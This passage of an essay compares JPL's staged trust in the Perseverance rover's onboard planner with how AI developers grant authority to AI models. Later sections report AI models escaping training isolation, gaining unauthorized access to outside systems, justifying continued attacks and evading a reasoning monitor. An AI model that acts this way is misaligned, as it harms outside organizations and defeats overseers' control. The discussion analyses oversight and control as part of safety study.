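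The team dropped a formal set of tests with randomly varied conditions because it judged that real plans and data from Mars had made them unnecessary. Reich and Chien say those tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. Real data is a better guide to ordinary days than guesswork, but it is less reliable for conditions the rover had not yet met. The plans the team adapted came from sols 100 to 600, about three-quarters of a Martian year.

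Staff also needed preparation. In July and November 2022, the team rehearsed with the planner on the Earth-based rover. From February to May 2023, it held weekly walkthroughs with scientists. Between May and July, Perseverance used the planner in three short trials, which the team called "toe-dips", to demonstrate basic capabilities. A final rehearsal followed in August. More than 150 staff completed a course of seven sessions before the planner went into routine use on 5 October.

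Even then, the team held back some of the planner's abilities. The first release could save energy only for later sols, and about 20% of the savings went to waste because of limits on the battery's charge. A second release was to let the planner spend saved energy on the same sol for activities that operators had marked as optional.

### Results on Mars

By 25 September 2025, the Onboard Planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols, carried out 11,864 activities and made 10,688 scheduling runs. Chien reports very few anomalies, none of which forced operators to return to the old method. Operators did return to it for about three weeks in November 2023, during solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and interferes with radio signals. In *Trusted AI on Mars*, a conference abstract with the same title as his earlier slides, Chien (2026) reports that the totals had passed 400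 plans, 700 sols and 12,000 activities by December 2025.

This is a good record, and far longer than the Remote Agent's 48 hours. If every sol carried the same independent chance of a failure serious enough to bring back the old method, 656 sols without one would be consistent with a chance of up to about one in 220 per sol, at 95% confidence. Freed and colleagues suggest that the best source of trust in complex software may be a long history of use, preferably by many users in different applications. The Onboard Planner now has a long history of use, but on only one rover.

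The planner's effect on productivity is harder to determine. In October 2026, Chien and colleagues wrote in the magazine *Eos* that it had significantly reduced the rover's idle time. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's* (Aerospace America, 2026) reported a paper's finding that science productivity had risen by more than 10%.

The developers had earlier published a narrower estimate, based on an informal analysis of the optional activities that the planner fitted in over more than 300 sols. The rover successfully carried out 96% of them, which added about 7.7% to the activities operators had requested directly. This count gives a routine photograph the same weight as an important measurement. Operators might also have fitted in some of the same activities under the old method.

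The count also leaves out the benefit Chien considers more valuable. When the rover ends a sol with more energy left, it can avoid using a later sol to recharge, and it finishes a series of dependent observations sooner. Measuring this benefit requires estimating how long the same work would have taken under the old method. Comparing the results with the rover's first two and a half years isn't enough, because the terrain and the scientists' goals also changed.

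The planner can also improve the quality of the data. SHERLOC, a science instrument on the rover, works best within a certain temperature range. Under the old method, operators allowed extra heating time in case it was cold, so the instrument was often too warm when it took measurements. The planner can start heating later on a warm day, or take the measurement as soon as SHERLOC is ready.

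## How the space lessons compare with debates about trusting AI

The Onboard Planner's record on Mars is evidence of its trustworthiness, meaning whether it deserves people's reliance. Trust is people's willingness to rely on it, which can be more or less than the record justifies. In *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, Jones, Stafford and colleagues (2021) describe a trusted system as one that has met the assessor's threshold of confidence, and a trustworthy system as one that should meet it.

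People may refuse to use a system that deserves their trust, or rely on one that doesn't. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), co-written by JPL assurance engineer Martin Feather, reviews research on both problems. People tend to assume at first that an automated system is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes an error. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch a system off. But people with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it.

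How reliable a system needs to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose relying on it brings a benefit b when it works and a loss c when it fails. Relying on it is worthwhile on average only if its chance of working is greater than c / (b + c). If the loss is as large as the benefit, that chance must be over 50%. If the loss is 99 times as large, it must be over 99%. It can therefore make sense to rely on the same software for scheduling photographs but not for firing an engine.

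### Scoring autonomy and trust separately

Hobbs and colleagues argue that the TRL scale is poorly suited to autonomy, partly because it assumes that people will control the technology and supply the values and judgment. They propose using two more nine-level scales alongside it.

The autonomy scale covers how well tests have shown that the software works, how mature its code is, how well it fits its intended setting, and how well operators can work with it. The trust scale depends on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. The lowest levels require acceptance only from its designer, and then from a tester. Level 5 requires an operator to accept it in a simulation, level 7 in real operations, and level 8 in conditions known to cause errors. At level 9, the whole community of operators accepts it. High trust in an immature system is overconfidence, and low trust in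 a mature one is underconfidence.

The worked example is a hypothetical neural network that has learned by trial and error to dock one satellite with another. Because its developers can't fully inspect how it makes decisions, they surround it with simpler safety software that can intervene. At level 8, the satellite plans its actions for each phase of the approach but waits for operators' permission to carry them out.

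By these definitions, the Onboard Planner could not reach level 9, the top of the autonomy scale, no matter how long it ran on Perseverance, because that level requires success in several programs. There is a stronger case for placing AEGIS at level 9, because it has worked on three rovers.

The scales are a first proposal, and some of the criteria need work. Level 6 of the autonomy scale requires code that meets every flight standard, but level 7 repeats level 3's requirement for "early prototypes". The trust scale also can't show whether the operators' trust is justified, so a score of 9 is only reassuring if the autonomy score is about as high.

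### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

JPL tried a very different kind of software on 8 and 10 December 2025, when it had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose generative AI model, plan two of Perseverance's drives. Generative AI produces new material, such as text or computer code, from patterns learned in training.

Rover drivers normally study the terrain and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. For these drives, JPL gave that job to the model. It used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 meters on the second.

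JPL's release describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners". That is true of the first draft, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a larger role for people. JPL's engineers supplied the model with data and experience from years of driving, then reviewed its plans and made only minor changes. In one place, ground-level pictures that the model hadn't been given showed the drivers more clearly where sand ripples bordered a narrow passage, so they adjusted the route. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

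Checking a plan on Earth requires much less trust than letting the planner act alone. Engineers can examine a route in detail, and reject it, without knowing how the model produced it. To trust the planner, they would need to know how it behaves on terrain it hasn't seen, when nobody is there to correct it. Two successful drives are weak evidence of this, because people had corrected the routes first, and because even a planner whose routes failed three times out of four would get two in a row right about 6% of the time.

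The rover also had protection from its own navigation software, which can steer around obstacles between waypoints. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that this software has driven most of Perseverance's journey. Hobbs and colleagues describe a further safeguard on Curiosity. During a drive, its software checks eight times a second for problems such as too steep a tilt, and stops the rover if it finds one.

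The engineers estimate that using the model will halve the time they spend planning routes. That estimate comes from the model's maker and rests on a short trial. The saving will also depend on how much people continue to check the model's routes. If busy drivers begin to approve routes after only a glance, they will be relying on the model without having decided that it deserves their trust.

Another proposal is to let the AI model explain plans without making them. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers scientists' questions about routes from a conventional planner. They expect people to trust it more readily because it doesn't directly influence the planner's decisions. In their tests, 90.9% of its answers were faithful to the planner's output, far more than when the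 same model had no access to the planning tools. But if scientists use the answers to decide whether to approve a route, the roughly one in eleven that are unfaithful can still lead to a bad drive.

### What AI developers have in common with JPL

General-purpose models now do long tasks on computers with little supervision, so their developers also have to decide how much authority to give software they can't test in every situation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a policy with three stages for a model: research, use by the company's staff, and public release. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment. A safety review comes before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or drop a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

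The policy also adopts safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published seven weeks earlier, calls them an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI itself makes the comparisons with aviation and nuclear power, but the parallels with JPL are inferences from the two organizations' documents. The most obvious is that JPL, like OpenAI, granted authority in stages, through Perseverance's short trials and Earth Observing-1's shadow mode. However, JPL's software did much the same job at every stage, while OpenAI's models take on a bigger one. When staff begin using a model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so its good behavior in isolation is weaker evidence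 of what it will do next.

Human review is also harder when there is much more to check. JPL's drivers had two routes to check, while Anthropic had about 481 million transcripts to search when it looked for cases of its models reaching the internet during tests and training. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and the company used Claude to review those.

People may be too slow to intervene even when they are watching. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's models got past its isolation during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. Unlike a spacecraft's operators, these people faced almost no signal delay, yet stopping the work still took hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's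 output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

### A boundary that did not hold

Bounded autonomy depends on the limits actually being in place. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

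Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. The flight software on the Earth Observing-1 satellite rejected dangerous commands from any source. The sentence in the models' instructions only described a limit, and the people running the tests had assumed the limit existed.

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further analysis, it decided the models' behavior was also at fault. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. In the most serious case, researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behavior did not meaningfully change until that evidence was unambiguous. In another case,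 a model stopped its attack once it realized where it was, but it kept going in most of the reruns.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Some of Earth Observing-1's checks had a similar weakness, because they were derived from the same model the planner used. Anthropic found that other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such misbehavior.

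### Where the comparison is weakest

Because engineers had written every step of the Onboard Planner's scheduler, JPL could prove that it always finishes. Nobody writes a neural network's behavior line by line. It is also hard to turn "doesn't act recklessly" into a requirement as clear as "finishes after a limited number of steps." *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, identifies the lack of clear requirements as a major obstacle to verifying new kinds of autonomous systems. Safety software for a docking satellite can measure distance and speed, but a model with internet access can do harm in too many ways for a short list of measurements to cover.

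Evidence about AI models also goes out of date quickly. Topcu and colleagues stress that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in its intended context. The Onboard Planner has built up about two Earth years of experience, whereas one of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and by September the company was testing Claude Opus 5. In a simulation based on the most serious incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but it also means that one model's record can't simply be applied to the next.

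Competition rewards teams proposing NASA missions for using technology that has already flown, but it rewards AI companies for having the newest model. Still, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its isolation. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement might be difficult.

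The people who bear the cost of a failure are different too. If the Onboard Planner had disabled Perseverance, NASA and the scientists who use its data would have suffered most of the loss. In one of Anthropic's incidents, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that the model had published. Suppose again that a failure costs 99 times what a success gains, but that the developer pays only a tenth of the cost. The developer would then gain on average from any system that worked more than about 91% of the time, although society as a whole would need 99%. (Spaceflight can harm outsiders as well. Hobbs and colleagues mention a collision in orbit whose debris causes further collisions.)

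### How much caution to copy

These differences strengthen the case for AI developers to be at least as careful as JPL. Developers have fewer proofs to rely on and less time to build a track record, and their mistakes may harm strangers. On this view, they should confirm that a boundary works before depending on it, and give a model more authority only after seeing how it behaves with less.

The opposite reading starts from what Amini and colleagues complain about, that NASA neglects useful, low-risk functions even after they have flown. Hobbs and colleagues warn that rejecting a reliable system is inefficient and raises costs. Topcu and colleagues, writing about autonomy in general, warn that weak requirements put the public at risk now, while requirements that are too strong may stifle innovation and leave society exposed to later shocks.

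The two readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of caution. JPL's authors object to missions choosing old methods mainly for their familiarity, but not to testing, which the Perseverance team did for two years before routine use. An AI developer could copy the testing without the preference for flight-proven methods, which would make little sense for models that last only months.

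Testing AI models the way the Perseverance team tested its planner would take time. The rover kept working under the old method during the tests, and no rival gained from the wait. An AI company can also keep selling its previous model while it tests the next, but it may lose customers to a competitor that tests less. This is a reason for companies to slow down together, and Anthropic says it supports a coordinated pace that outsiders could verify.
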